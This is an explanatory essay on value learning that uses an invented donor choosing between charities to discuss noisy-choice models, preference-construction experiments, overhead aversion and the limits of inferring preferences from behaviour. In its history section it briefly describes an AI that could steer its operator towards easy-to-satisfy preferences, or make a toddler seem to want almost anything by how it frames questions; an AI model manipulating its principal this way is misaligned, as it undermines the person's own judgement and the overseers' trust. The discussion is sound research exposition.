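# How an AI can learn what a person wants when their criteria are vague or inconsistent

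## The problem: a request the person cannot fully explain

Value learning is a branch of AI research in which an AI infers what a person wants from their choices, statements or feedback, instead of being given a finished goal. Researchers turned to it because most goals are hard to write down in full. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) describes a very capable machine told to cure cancer. The instruction doesn't rule out stealing resources or kidnapping people to experiment on, though whoever gave it would surely object to both.

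People often lack the definite set of preferences that most value learning methods assume is there for the AI to find. A person may use a word like "good" without a settled meaning, leave out something they care about, have no opinion yet, or contradict themselves from one question to the next. In those cases, studying the person more closely will not help the AI much. The AI has to help them work out an answer, and it may end up supplying one of its own.

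### A donor with 10,000 dollars

The person an AI acts for is its principal, a word economists and lawyers have long used for someone who delegates a task. AI developers now use it too. Anthropic counts itself, the businesses that build on its Claude models, and the end users among Claude's principals. The example from here on has one principal, a donor with 10,000 dollars who asks an AI for "a good charity". The donor says only that the charity should be near home and have low overhead, meaning it spends little of its income on administration and fundraising.

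People already bring requests like this to software. *AI & Innovation*, from the charity monitor BBB Wise Giving Alliance, describes AskGive, a conversational tool that helps donors find trustworthy organisations. The Life You Can Save, which promotes effective giving, offers a tool that suggests charities to fit a visitor's goals and values.

Suppose the AI has three candidates: a charity that hands out malaria bed nets far away, a food bank in the donor's town, and a fund for research that may not succeed. It rates each from 0 to 1 on four criteria, such as effect per dollar. The charities and scores are invented.

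| | Effect per dollar | Strength of evidence | Nearness | Low overhead | Total, Profile 1 | Total, Profile 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bed nets | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Food bank | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Research fund | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Weight in Profile 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | | |
| Weight in Profile 2 | 0.375 | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.075 | | |

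Each charity's total is a weighted sum of its scores on the four criteria. Each score is multiplied by that criterion's weight, which is its share of the total score, and the results are added. The four weights add up to 1. Under Profile 1, the total for the bed nets is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.68.

Profile 2 doubles the weight of nearness and cuts the weights of effect, evidence and overhead by a quarter each, which moves the food bank from second place to first. If those three weights stay in the same proportions to one another, the two charities tie when the weight of nearness is two sevenths, or about 0.29. The AI can't tell from what the donor has said whether they weight nearness above or below 0.29, and quite possibly there is no fact of the matter.

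A weighted sum also assumes that the criteria trade against each other at a fixed rate, so that enough nearness makes up for any shortfall in lives saved. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, doubt that people always have such a rate. Some options are good in such different ways that a person neither prefers one nor finds them equal. If the donor sees the nets and the food bank this way, neither profile describes them.

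### What most methods assume

A reward function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, and the AI tries to bring about outcomes with high numbers. The weighted sums with Profile 1 and Profile 2 are both reward functions. Value-learning researchers usually assume that the principal already has one such function, that it stays the same while the AI learns it, and that the principal's choices reveal it with some noise.

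Zhi-Xuan and colleagues trace the assumption to rational choice theory in economics and find it in several standard techniques. Inverse reinforcement learning infers from a person's behaviour the reward function that would explain it. Developers train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fits a reward function to people's choices between pairs of answers.

Nobody supposes that people always pick what they most prefer. The standard way to allow for mistakes is a rule called Boltzmann rationality, after a distribution in physics:

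P(option) ∝ exp(β × score)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing exp(β × score) for each option by the sum of these values across all options gives the probabilities. The number β (beta) sets how reliably the person picks the option with the highest score. For a donor whose true weights are those of Profile 1, the scores have no influence at β = 0, and each charity has a one-in-three chance. At β = 1 the chances are 37% for the nets, 33% for the food bank and 30% for the research fund, which is still close to guessing. At β = 10 they are 71%, 21% and 7%, and at β = 50 the donor picks the nets more than 99% of the time.

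With only two options, the probability of choosing one depends on the difference between their scores. A donor with β = 10 and Profile 1 would choose the nets over the food bank about 77% of the time. Statisticians call this pairwise case the Bradley-Terry model, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes it as the common choice for comparisons in RLHF, usually with β set to 1.

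*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives a reasonable argument for the Boltzmann rule. If a person settles for options that fall short of the best by some average amount, the Boltzmann rule is the pattern of choices that adds no further assumption about them. Each average shortfall corresponds to exactly one β. For the donor with Profile 1, β = 10 corresponds to an average shortfall of about 0.04 points.

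β itself is awkward to pin down. Only the product of β and the score enters the rule, so halving every score and doubling β leaves all the probabilities as they were. According to the *Survey*, an AI therefore cannot estimate β from choices alone; it needs some choices for which the scores are already known. Guessing too high does the most damage, as *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found through theory and experiment. The reason is easy to see in the donor's case: an AI that assumes a very reliable donor will read a careless click on the research fund as a considered judgement.

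Researchers have tried to model the noise more realistically. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) argue that a fixed β treats all errors as random, when known biases push many of them in the same direction. They use a language model to estimate how likely a given comparison is to reflect such a bias, and they lower β for comparisons that probably do, so that these count for less. They explicitly assume that people hold true preferences which the bias obscures. This assumption is reasonable for a donor who misread a chart about malaria, but if the donor has never settled how much nearness matters, there is no true weight for the AI to recover.

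(There is a separate limit on inference from behaviour, which applies even to people with perfectly definite preferences: as de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, points out, they care about much more than their actions can show.)

### How alignment researchers came to the problem

Early proposals for value learning in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act reliably on people's values, assumed that the AI was uncertain about those values. GreaterWrong's *Value Learning*, a community reference page, credits the idea to Daniel Dewey. In 2011 he suggested that a machine should consider a pool of possible utility functions (called reward functions here), give each a probability based on what it has observed, and choose the action with the best expected value across the pool. In the donor's case, the AI would consider both profiles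 and update their probabilities as evidence came in. The scheme works well when only the AI does not know the donor's weights, but it has no obvious way to represent a donor who does not know them either.

Soares raised that second possibility in 2015. He asked how a system could learn to act as intended when its operators have "poor introspective access to their own goals and evaluation criteria", and he described human preferences as often contradictory. The natural remedy is to ask the operator clarifying questions, but he also noted that a system that can influence its operator might steer them towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. Forbidding all influence would not be a workable safeguard, because every clarifying question influences the operator a little.

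Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant described a more general form of the problem in *Robust Delegation*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2018. They consider any agent, human or artificial, that builds or appoints a more capable successor to pursue its goals. The first agent may be unable to specify exactly what it wants, which makes it hard to guarantee that the successor will serve those wants. It is also hard for the successor to respect goals that it can see are inconsistent.

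In one illustration, a capable robot acts on behalf of a toddler. They are playing an assistance game, a formal model in which an AI and a person share a reward function that the AI does not know at the start. The toddler may be too erratic to count as pursuing any goal, and the robot can make the toddler seem to want almost anything by choosing how to set up its questions. An adult donor is much steadier. But the AI still decides which charities to show, in what order and in which words, and a donor who hasn't settled how much each criterion matters has little basis for challenging those choices.

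Psychologists have collected evidence for decades that people can form a preference while choosing or answering, which they call preference construction. People rank options differently depending on whether someone asks them to choose, rate or name a price. They favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, though the two figures carry the same information. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews much of this evidence for an AI audience and concludes that elicitation, the drawing out of preferences through questions, examples or dialogue, is itself an intervention. The paper proposes a framework but reports no new experiment, and the findings it reviews do not show that every preference is made up on the spot. It describes abstract values such as security and benevolence as relatively persistent. A donor can be sure that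 suffering is bad without knowing how much an extra mile of distance should matter.

### Four different conditions

"The donor's criteria are unclear" could mean at least four things, and an AI that treats them alike will go wrong in most cases.

"Near home" is a vague criterion because the donor's present understanding of it does not settle borderline cases. The food bank in town is near, and the villages that receive the nets are not. A homeless shelter in the next city, an hour's drive away, is a borderline case, and the donor has never had to decide how far "near" extends.

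The donor also left things out. An unarticulated criterion is one that the person would recognise as theirs but did not mention. Suppose this donor would say "well, obviously" if someone asked whether it matters how much good each dollar does. An AI that scored only the criteria the donor mentioned, nearness and overhead, would rank the food bank first and the nets last, whatever weights it gave them. Yet if Profile 1 is right, those two criteria carry only 0.3 of the total weight and the nets are the best choice. Soares quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's more general warning that a system that optimises for some variables will often push the ones left out to extreme values, including ones that people care about.

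An unformed preference is one that the person does not yet have and could form only after seeing examples or learning facts. For example, a donor may never have considered whether they would rather fund modest but certain help this year or research with a small chance of a large benefit in twenty years. If the AI asks them directly, they will say they don't know or, worse, make a guess that the AI mistakes for a preference.

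*AcCoRD* (2026) tests how well AI shopping assistants serve users whose preferences emerge along the way. It distinguishes preferences the user holds but has not stated, such as a shoe size, from "triggered" preferences, which arise only when the assistant shows the user something new, such as a running shoe with a carbon-fibre plate. Triggered preferences were among the hardest for all five models tested. The best of the five, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (since replaced by newer models), met all of a user's preferences less than 30% of the time.

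Those users were language models following a script, but there is some evidence from people too. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) asked 25 participants about ten features of a sweater they might buy. For each feature, a participant could answer directly, request examples or request a technical explanation. All of them asked for help with at least one feature. They could then state a preference in 85% of the cases where they had requested examples and 75% of those where they had requested an explanation.

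That seems good evidence that asking is often not enough, though the sample is small and the stakes were low. It's weaker evidence that the help led people to preferences of their own, because any written answer counted as a preference and nobody checked whether it lasted. The simulated shoppers in both projects are also a limited model of a real donor, because their designers wrote the "unformed" preference in advance to match a target product, and the agent's task was to unlock it.

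The last condition is inconsistent preferences, which are judgements that no single ranking of the options can satisfy, or that change with the wording of the question. Suppose the donor compares the charities two at a time and picks the nets over the food bank, the food bank over the research fund, and the research fund over the nets. No reward function fits these choices, because the nets would have to score both higher and lower than the research fund.

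The noisy choice rule accommodates such answers by treating them as errors. For a donor with Profile 1 and β = 10, this circle would come up by accident about one time in twenty, so an AI that sees it once can reasonably ignore it. If the donor gives the same circular answers every time, the best-fitting scores are all equal, and the AI concludes that the donor has no preference among the three charities and chooses at random.

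## Finding out why the person's criteria are unclear

Suppose the donor says they can't decide between the bed nets and the food bank. They may have a settled preference but struggle to put it into words, lack a fact they need, or have no preference yet. Most of the tests an AI could use to tell these cases apart can be adapted from psychologists' experiments on preference construction.

### Choosing a bet and pricing it

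In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) showed 173 students pairs of bets with about the same average payoff. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the long shot had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Both are worth about $3.95 on average. The students first picked the bet they would rather play from each pair. About an hour later, they saw the bets again, one at a time, and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. The bets and sales were imaginary.

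Someone with a single underlying preference would put the higher price on the bet they had picked. But 127 of the 173 students later put the higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had picked the safe bet. The students didn't seem torn when they picked, either. On a four-point scale, the strength of their preference for the safe bet averaged 3.10 for choices they later contradicted and 3.06 for those they didn't.

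Carelessness can't explain the pattern. Suppose a student truly prefers the safe bet with probability p, the same in both tasks, and sometimes reports the opposite by mistake, with one error rate for picking and another for pricing. Let a be the share of answers that favour the safe bet both times and d the share that favour the long shot both times. Let b be the share that pick the safe bet but price the long shot higher, and c the share that do the reverse. Some algebra removes the error rates:

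p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c))

A single preference plus random error cannot produce the students' answers. Their answers gave a = 0.085, b = 0.425, c = 0.031 and d = 0.459, which would require p(1 − p) to be about 0.29, but p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25.

Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people who name a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it down too little, so the $16 raises the price they name for the long shot, whereas people who choose directly between the bets have no such starting point.

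In another version of the experiment, 14 students played for real money and answered every question three times. Eleven still contradicted themselves on some or all pairs of bets, and the experimenter then tried to talk them out of it. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three changed only after hearing how a trader could exploit them by selling them the long shot at their own price, swapping it for the safe bet they said they preferred, buying the safe bet back at their own lower price, and starting again. Two refused to change anything and insisted that both answers were how they felt.

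Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) reviews two decades of attempts to eliminate these reversals. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out in 1979 to discredit the finding with stronger incentives and tighter controls, but they replicated it. Reversals did disappear in experimental markets where people traded repeatedly, saw the results and paid heavily for inconsistency, but a donor gets very little of that kind of feedback.

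The weights an AI learns by asking can depend on how it phrases the question. Slovic's review reports that when respondents had to choose between two road safety programmes, 67% chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When other respondents filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, only 4% of their answers implied a preference for that programme. In the donor's case, an AI that asks "which charity?" and an AI that asks "how much more good would the nets have to do to make up for the distance?" might form different profiles of the same person.

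Not every finding of this kind has held up. An older experiment seemed to show that people pick the option with more striking good and bad points when asked to choose one, but reject that same option when asked to reject one. *Accentuation and compatibility* describes a close replication with 1,026 people in which the overall effect was zero.

### One charity or two

What people say they want also depends on how many options they see. In an experiment in *The evaluability hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996), people said how much they would pay for one or both of two music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and was in good condition, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more if it was the intact one, while people who saw both offered more for the one with more entries. A torn cover is easy to judge on its own, but few people know whether 10,000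 entries is a lot without another dictionary to compare.

In later experiments by Hsee (1998), people who each saw only one set of dinnerware valued a set of 24 intact pieces above a set with 31 intact pieces and a few broken ones. *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), a conference talk, reports repeating the 1998 experiments with 403 people. The preference for less appeared again in every experiment, though in one it was less than half its original size.

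Caviola, Faulmüller and colleagues (2014), in *The evaluability bias in charitable giving*, suspected that overhead works like the torn cover. They told 94 Americans about one or both of two imaginary charities. For every $1,000 it received, the first spent $600 on administration and saved five lives, while the second spent $50 and saved two. Among people who read about only one charity, those who read about the first said they would give it $156 on average, and those who read about the second said $254. People who read about both said they would give $310 to the first and $102 to the second.

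A second study of 201 people varied the overhead of the more effective charity. Each version appeared either alone or beside a charity that saved two lives with 5% overhead.

| Lives saved per $1,000 | Overhead | Average gift when alone | Average gift beside the two-life charity | Gift to the two-life charity in that pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | $284 | $358 | $60 |
| 5 | 30% | $192 | $294 | $143 |
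| 5 | 90% | $117 | $241 | $161 |
| 2 | 5% | $316 | | |

When people saw one charity, their gifts depended on overhead, not on lives saved. The two charities with 5% overhead got about the same, although one saved two and a half times as many people. When people saw two charities side by side, they gave more to the more effective one in all three pairs, though the gap in the 90% pair was small enough to be chance. Gifts to the more effective charity still fell from $358 to $241 as its overhead rose, even though it saved five lives in every version. People may dislike overhead for its own sake, or they may take it as a sign of waste or corruption, which Caviola and colleagues say they can't rule out.

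The other two studies varied this design. In one, 84 people considered climate charities. Those who saw only one charity gave an average of $230 to the low-overhead charity and $129 to the one that cut two and a half times as much carbon dioxide. Those who saw both gave $181 and $240 respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. In the last study, 143 people read about a single charity that saved two lives. Those who read only that gave $287 on average, while those who read that it saved two out of every ten people at risk gave $224. Including a reference point in the description had some of the same effect as showing a second charity.

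These gifts were all hypothetical. Spiteri (2022), in *Does the evaluability bias hold when giving to animal charities?*, repeated the first study with 250 people in Britain, half of whom read about animals instead. Spiteri gave 5% of what they pledged to real charities. When people saw both charities, the result for human lives held up well, with £65 going to the more effective charity and £35 to the other. When people saw only one, the low-overhead charity got £79 and the more effective one £65. Spiteri reports that gap as significant (p = 0.045), but that p-value fits only a one-sided test, and an ordinary two-sided test would give about 0.09. The results for animals pointed the same way but were weaker.

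There is good evidence that people favour lives saved when they can compare options, and somewhat weaker evidence that they favour low overhead when they can't.

### Why people dislike overhead

The AI should keep low overhead as a criterion if the donor minds overhead in itself, but if they want it as a way to do more good, the AI should help them do that. Gneezy, Keenan and Gneezy (2014), in *Avoiding overhead aversion in charity*, tried to separate possible reasons for avoiding overhead. They asked 449 students which of two real charities should receive $100, and carried out one student's decision. One was a youth charity with no overhead, and the other was a clean water charity whose overhead varied. When the clean water charity had no overhead, 73% of students picked it. That share was 67% with 5% overhead and 49% with 50% overhead, but 71% when the researchers said that someone else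 had already paid the 50%.

If students had treated high overhead as a sign of bad management, it should have put them off no matter who paid for it. Gneezy and colleagues concluded that donors want their own money to go directly to the cause. That seems plausible, but the experiment's weakness here is that a student who cared only about clean water would also have had a good reason to switch. In the group whose 50% overhead nobody covered, the water charity would have received only $50.

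In the field experiment, a foundation sent letters to 40,000 people, asking them to support education projects that cost $20,000 each. A quarter of the letters mentioned no earlier gift, and these raised $8,040. The rest mentioned $10,000 from a private donor. They raised another $13,220 when they called it seed money, $12,210 when they said it would match new gifts, and $23,120 when they said it would cover overhead. The foundation could also spend seed money on overhead, so most of the difference between $13,220 and $23,120 must come from the description.

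For *Avoiding overhead aversion in charity*, FORRT's online atlas of replications lists one replication, from 2018, marked as a success. In *If Someone Else Pays for Overhead, Do Donors Still Care?*, Charles, Sloan and Schubert tested people who weren't students and found that, when someone else had covered the overhead, they still avoided a charity with an overhead ratio of 33% but not one with 67%. This mixed result is hard to explain simply. In *What drives overhead aversion in charity?*, a field experiment on fundraising costs, Cagala, Rincke and Tuset Cueva (2023) found that information about a charity's efficiency made no difference to people with only a weak commitment to the cause.

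The motive probably varies from person to person, and one person can have several. Uri Gneezy writes in Behavioral Scientist's *The Psychology of Overhead Aversion* that he knows he should care about impact and not overhead, but in practice he cares about both.

### Were the preferences there all along?

One reasonable objection is that people may have stable preferences that are hard to report, just as everyone has a body temperature even if the thermometer is inaccurate. If so, the donor already gives nearness a certain weight, and the AI needs a better way to measure it.

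Several of the results above fit the reply. People show their concern for lives saved as soon as they have something to compare. Nine of the eleven students who contradicted themselves were willing to revise an answer once they understood the problem. Simon and colleagues (2008) found that the shifts in people's preferences while they make a decision had faded within a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another, which implies that people had baseline preferences to return to.

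Simon and colleagues instead interpret their result as showing that people build a preference to get through the decision at hand and aren't bound by it afterwards. The reply also needs to include an account of which measurement is accurate. Side-by-side comparison brings out the criterion that seems to matter more, but it can also distort judgment, because people who look at two outcomes together sometimes overestimate how much the difference will matter to them later. FORRT's entry on *Distinction Bias* lists a mixed replication of that claim, in which people who compared the options did overestimate how much happier they would be to sell 160 copies of a book than 80. Caviola and colleagues say their own studies don't prove that people misreport their values.

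Both sides are probably right about different things. People seem to have a stable preference for saving more lives, since they return to it whenever they can judge the number of lives saved. But they seem to work out on the spot how they would trade lives against money, distance or overhead, given the gap between 67% and 4% in the road safety problem. As a rough rule, if the donor's answers converge once the AI removes an obstacle, such as a missing comparison, the donor already had the preference but found it hard to report. If each way of asking keeps producing a different answer, the AI has no good reason to call any one of them the donor's real preference.

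### Four tests on the donor

An AI could apply this rule through five tests, in order: repeat the question, reword it, show the options one at a time and then together, supply a missing fact, and slightly improve one option. The order matters because the donor can't forget a comparison or a fact once they've seen it. Some evidence supports each test individually, but nobody seems to have studied the whole sequence.

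Repeating the question is the cheapest. Say the donor picks the nets on Monday and the food bank on Thursday. This is weaker evidence of an unsettled preference than it looks. A donor with Profile 1 and β = 10 picks the nets over the food bank 77% of the time, so two answers from that donor would differ about 36% of the time through noise alone. The AI needs several repeats, and it should leave time between them, since the donor's enthusiasm for a fresh choice may fade within the hour. (Whether people's moral judgements hold up over longer periods is a question for later.)

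A person can give the same answer every time and still have inconsistent criteria. In an interview that Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed, one student chose the safe bet over the long shot all three times he was asked. Yet he priced the safe bet at 400 points each time and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. Repeating either question alone would not have revealed that his choices contradicted his prices.

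An AI can reword a question to check whether the person's answer depends on the wording, but both versions have to ask for the same thing. For instance, a charity that spends 10 cents of each donated dollar on overhead also receives 10 dollars for each dollar of overhead. Geiser and Lewis (2021) found that people judge a charity more efficient when they read how many dollars it receives per dollar of overhead. If a donor's choice between the nets and the food bank depends on which description they read, the AI shouldn't use either choice to infer how much they care about overhead.

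An AI helping a donor choose between a food bank and another charity could ask which one the donor would pick, and also which one they would rather turn down. A donor who names the food bank both times may be in real conflict about it.

Before drawing that conclusion, the AI should check that the person meant the same thing by the same words both times. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, read 1,500 people's descriptions of how an AI should behave. About half asked for truthfulness, but some meant cited sources, some meant expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views included. Those differences were between people, but one donor could easily use "effective" to mean "helps many people" in one answer and "well run" in the next.

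Next, the AI shows each charity alone and asks how happy the donor would be to fund it, and then shows the two together. The food bank should do well alone because the donor can easily judge that it is in town and that its 0.9 for low overhead is good. Its 0.3 for effect per dollar is hard to judge until the donor sees the 0.9 for the nets. If the donor liked the food bank alone but chooses the nets when they see both, effect per dollar matters to them but was hard to judge without a comparison. If they understand the gap and still choose the food bank, the AI has better evidence than before that they care a lot about nearness, as in Profile 2. Because seeing the charities together can exaggerate the differences between them, the AI should ask a few days later whether the donor is still content with the chosen charity on its own.

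An AI can test whether a criterion stands in for something else by supplying a missing fact. The donor may want low overhead because they believe that low-overhead charities do more good per dollar. Caviola and colleagues cite studies that found no correlation between overhead and good done per dollar. If the donor hears this and stops caring about overhead, it was a proxy for good done per dollar, and the AI should shift the weight it gave overhead to that. If they still care, the AI can borrow the question from the student experiment and ask whether they would mind the nets charity's overhead if another donor had already paid it. If they wouldn't mind, that suggests they want their own money to go to the nets. If they would, that suggests they object to the spending itself or distrust charities that do a lot of it.

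Facts can also reveal a criterion that the donor never mentioned. A donor who understands every relevant fact and is still undecided may not have formed a preference yet.

### The small-improvement test

Suppose the donor still can't choose between the nets and the food bank after all this. They may be indifferent, meaning that they value the two equally, in which case the AI may as well toss a coin. Philosophers have a simple test for indifference.

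1. The donor says that neither charity is better than the other.
2. The AI describes a slightly better food bank, identical except that it has found a cheaper supplier. Its effect per dollar goes up from 0.3 to 0.32.
3. The AI checks that the donor prefers the improved food bank to the original. If they don't notice or don't care about the change, the test can't continue.
4. The AI asks the donor to choose between the improved food bank and the nets.

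If the donor valued the nets and the original food bank equally, anything better than the food bank would also be better than the nets, so the improvement would decide the choice. Similarly, if two people weigh exactly the same, either one becomes heavier than the other by picking up a coin. So if the donor still can't choose in step 4, they weren't indifferent in step 1.

A weighted sum gives the same result in this test as an indifferent person would. With a weight of two sevenths on nearness, both charities score 0.607. The cheaper supplier raises the food bank's score to 0.616, which breaks the tie.

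The AI should ask for a considered judgement in step 4, because a single click gives it very little information. Under the noisy choice rule with β = 10, raising one of two equal scores by 0.01 changes the chance of choosing it from 50% to about 52%. A pattern of choices is more informative. Suppose the donor picks the improved food bank over the original 99% of the time, but picks the nets half the time against either food bank. At β = 10, the 99% requires a gap of 0.46 between the food banks' scores. The even splits require the nets to have the same score as both food banks, so no reward function fits all three results.

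Some experimental evidence suggests that people often prefer one of two options they call equal. In a 1975 study that Slovic describes, people adjusted pairs of options until they found them equally good, and in a later session chose between them. They tended to pick the option that was better on the more important dimension, rather than choosing at random.

### Ignorance, vagueness or parity

If the donor prefers neither charity and isn't indifferent, the simplest explanation is that they have a definite ranking but don't know what it is. Suppose their weight for nearness lies somewhere between the 0.2 of Profile 1 and the 0.4 of Profile 2. At 0.2 the nets lead by 0.12, and at 0.4 the food bank leads by 0.16. The cheaper supplier adds about 0.01 to the food bank's total, which doesn't change the winner at either end of the range, so the donor is still unsure. The food bank's effect per dollar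 would have to rise from 0.3 to 0.54 to draw level under Profile 1. An AI could use the improvement needed to settle the donor's mind as a measure of their uncertainty, since a larger one means they are unsure about a wider range of weights.

Another interpretation, which uses the same arithmetic, is that the donor's criteria are vague. Their idea of a good charity doesn't settle how much nearness counts, just as the word "near" doesn't settle whether an hour's drive is near. Both profiles are acceptable ways of making the idea precise. The donor has nothing more to find out about themselves, though they could decide how much nearness should count.

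The philosopher Ruth Chang defends a third possibility, which she calls parity. Two options are on a par when they are comparable, but neither is better and they aren't equally good. Contrary to the usual assumption, Chang thinks this can happen, even when the person knows all the facts and their standards aren't vague. If the nets and the food bank are on a par for the donor, no fixed rate converts nearness into lives saved. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also raise this possibility as an objection to reward functions.

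One of Chang's arguments that such options are comparable can be applied to the donor. Suppose a food bank were so badly run that the nets were plainly better, and it then improved in small steps until it was as good as the one in the donor's town. It's hard to believe that a single small step could make two comparable charities incomparable, so by this argument the nets and the food bank in town must still be comparable. The obvious objection is that arguments by small steps are unreliable when vagueness is involved. Taking one grain from a heap never seems to leave something that isn't a heap, yet the heap disappears if someone keeps removing grains.

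The small-improvement test can't distinguish between these three readings, because the donor would stay undecided under all of them. Ignorance is the easiest to check for, since more facts, examples or time should eventually lead to an answer that the donor recognises as their own. Vagueness and parity are much harder to separate. An AI can ask the donor whether it would be a mistake simply to decide that nearness counts for a lot. Someone with a vague criterion may be happy to decide this, while someone for whom the charities are on a par may reply that they already know how much nearness matters, and that no such decision would make one charity better. These replies are weak evidence, and philosophers still disagree about whether parity exists. But under either reading, the AI would be wrong to record a tie or to treat the donor's eventual choice as proof of a weight they had held all along.

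| Test result | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The donor's answer varies over several repeats, with no pattern | Noise, or an unformed preference | Infer no weights yet; show concrete examples and ask again another day |
| The donor repeats the same contradictory answers | Inconsistent preferences | Show the donor both answers and ask which they would keep |
| An equivalent wording changes the answer | A word with two meanings, or inconsistent preferences | Ask what the word meant, then show both wordings together |
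| The food bank does well alone and the nets win side by side | Effect per dollar matters to the donor but is hard to judge alone | Keep a comparison in view, and check later that the donor is still content |
| A fact about overhead changes the answer for good | Overhead stood in for effect | Move the weight to effect, and look for other mistaken beliefs |
| A fact brings up a concern the donor never mentioned | An unarticulated criterion | Add it, and search for others |
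| A small improvement settles the choice | Indifference, or close to it | Let the small difference decide |
| A small improvement settles nothing, but more facts or time do | Ignorance of their own ranking | Go on supplying facts and examples while the answer is worth the effort |
| A small improvement settles nothing, and the donor would accept a ruling either way | A vague criterion | Work through borderline cases with the donor |
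| A small improvement settles nothing, and the donor's facts and standards are clear | Possibly parity | Explain what each choice gives up, and leave the choice to the donor |

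## What past choices reveal and what they do not

The tests in the previous section all take the donor's time. An AI could instead start with the donor's past choices, such as the gifts on their bank statements. The standard method for this is inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for a reward function that would explain the person's behaviour.

The method can work well. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey it alongside a closely related method from economics. The largest published application they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers weigh traffic against distance, hills and scenery, and it improved the quality of suggested routes by 16 to 24%. An earlier model of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes in a sample the researchers had held back. But people choose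 routes often and soon find out how good they were, whereas they give to charity less often and seldom learn what a gift achieved.

### Five gifts to the food bank

Suppose the records show that the donor had five chances to give to either the nets or the food bank and chose the food bank each time. The AI considers only two possible reward functions, Profile 1 and Profile 2, and updates their probabilities after each gift.

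Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 10, a donor picks the food bank over the nets 23% of the time with Profile 1 and 83% of the time with Profile 2. One gift to the food bank is therefore about 3.6 times as likely under Profile 2 as under Profile 1. Five independent gifts to the food bank are 3.6⁵, or about 600, times as likely. An AI that began with even odds would be 99.8% sure of Profile 2 after seeing all five.

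Suppose the donor made each gift after reading a leaflet whose only figures were the two charities' overheads. The donor went by those figures, as people often do when nothing else is easy to judge. The food bank scores 0.9 for low overhead and the nets score 0.5, so at β = 10 the donor picks the food bank 98% of the time, whichever profile describes their considered view.

| How the donor chose | Chance of one gift to the food bank | Chance of five in a row |
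|---|---|---|
| Weighed all four criteria, Profile 1 | 23% | 0.07% |
| Weighed all four criteria, Profile 2 | 83% | 40% |
| Went by the overhead figures, either profile | 98% | 91% |

Even a 10% prior chance that the leaflet story is true is enough to remove most of the AI's confidence, because the five gifts then favour Profile 2 over Profile 1 by only about 5 to 1. After twenty such gifts in a row, the odds fall to about 1.3 to 1, because a donor with Profile 2 should have picked the nets three or four times by then, while a donor who goes by the leaflet would hardly ever pick them.

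So the 600 to 1 ratio came from leaving an explanation off the list, which also had no entry for a donor who has never decided how much nearness matters.

Another possibility is that the donor cares only about low overhead and chose carefully. This donor would behave exactly like one distracted by the leaflet, so the AI could not tell which of them it was working for, however many more leaflets it saw the donor respond to.

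### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show that this problem is completely general. They divide a person into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. "Profile 1, but goes by the leaflet" is one such pair, and "Cares only about overhead, and chooses carefully" is another. Their argument has six steps.

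1. Grant the AI perfect knowledge of what the donor would do in every situation. It still has to find the planner and reward function behind that behaviour.
2. Every possible reward function fits. For any one of them, there is a planner that ignores it and simply does what the donor does.
3. Further observation can't help, since the AI already knows everything the donor would do.
4. A natural response is to prefer the simplest pair that fits, as scientists do with theories. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair.
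5. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the donor's behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than a plain description of that behaviour. But some absurd pairs are hardly any longer than the description. In one, the donor wants nothing and acts as they do regardless. In another, they want to do precisely what they do, and never make a mistake. In a third, they hate everything they do and always choose the worst option.
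6. A sensible pair needs extra information about which of the donor's choices are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. A rule that prefers simplicity will therefore favour the absurd pairs.

The last step is the weakest. Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture, and their argument for it is reasonable but not a proof. They give examples like the anchoring effect, in which an irrelevant number changes what people will pay. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a sensible account of a person would have to include many such details. They also cite evidence that people disagree about which choices are irrational, and that one person can change their mind about this.

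But simplicity fails even without that step. We can reverse the sign of every reward in any sensible pair and replace the planner with one that pursues the opposite of the rewards it is given. The behaviour stays the same, and the program is barely longer. If the donor really has Profile 2, the reversed pair describes someone who prefers the research fund to the nets and the nets to the food bank, but gives to the food bank because it is the option they want least. An AI that trusted the reversed pair would send the 10,000 dollars to the research fund.

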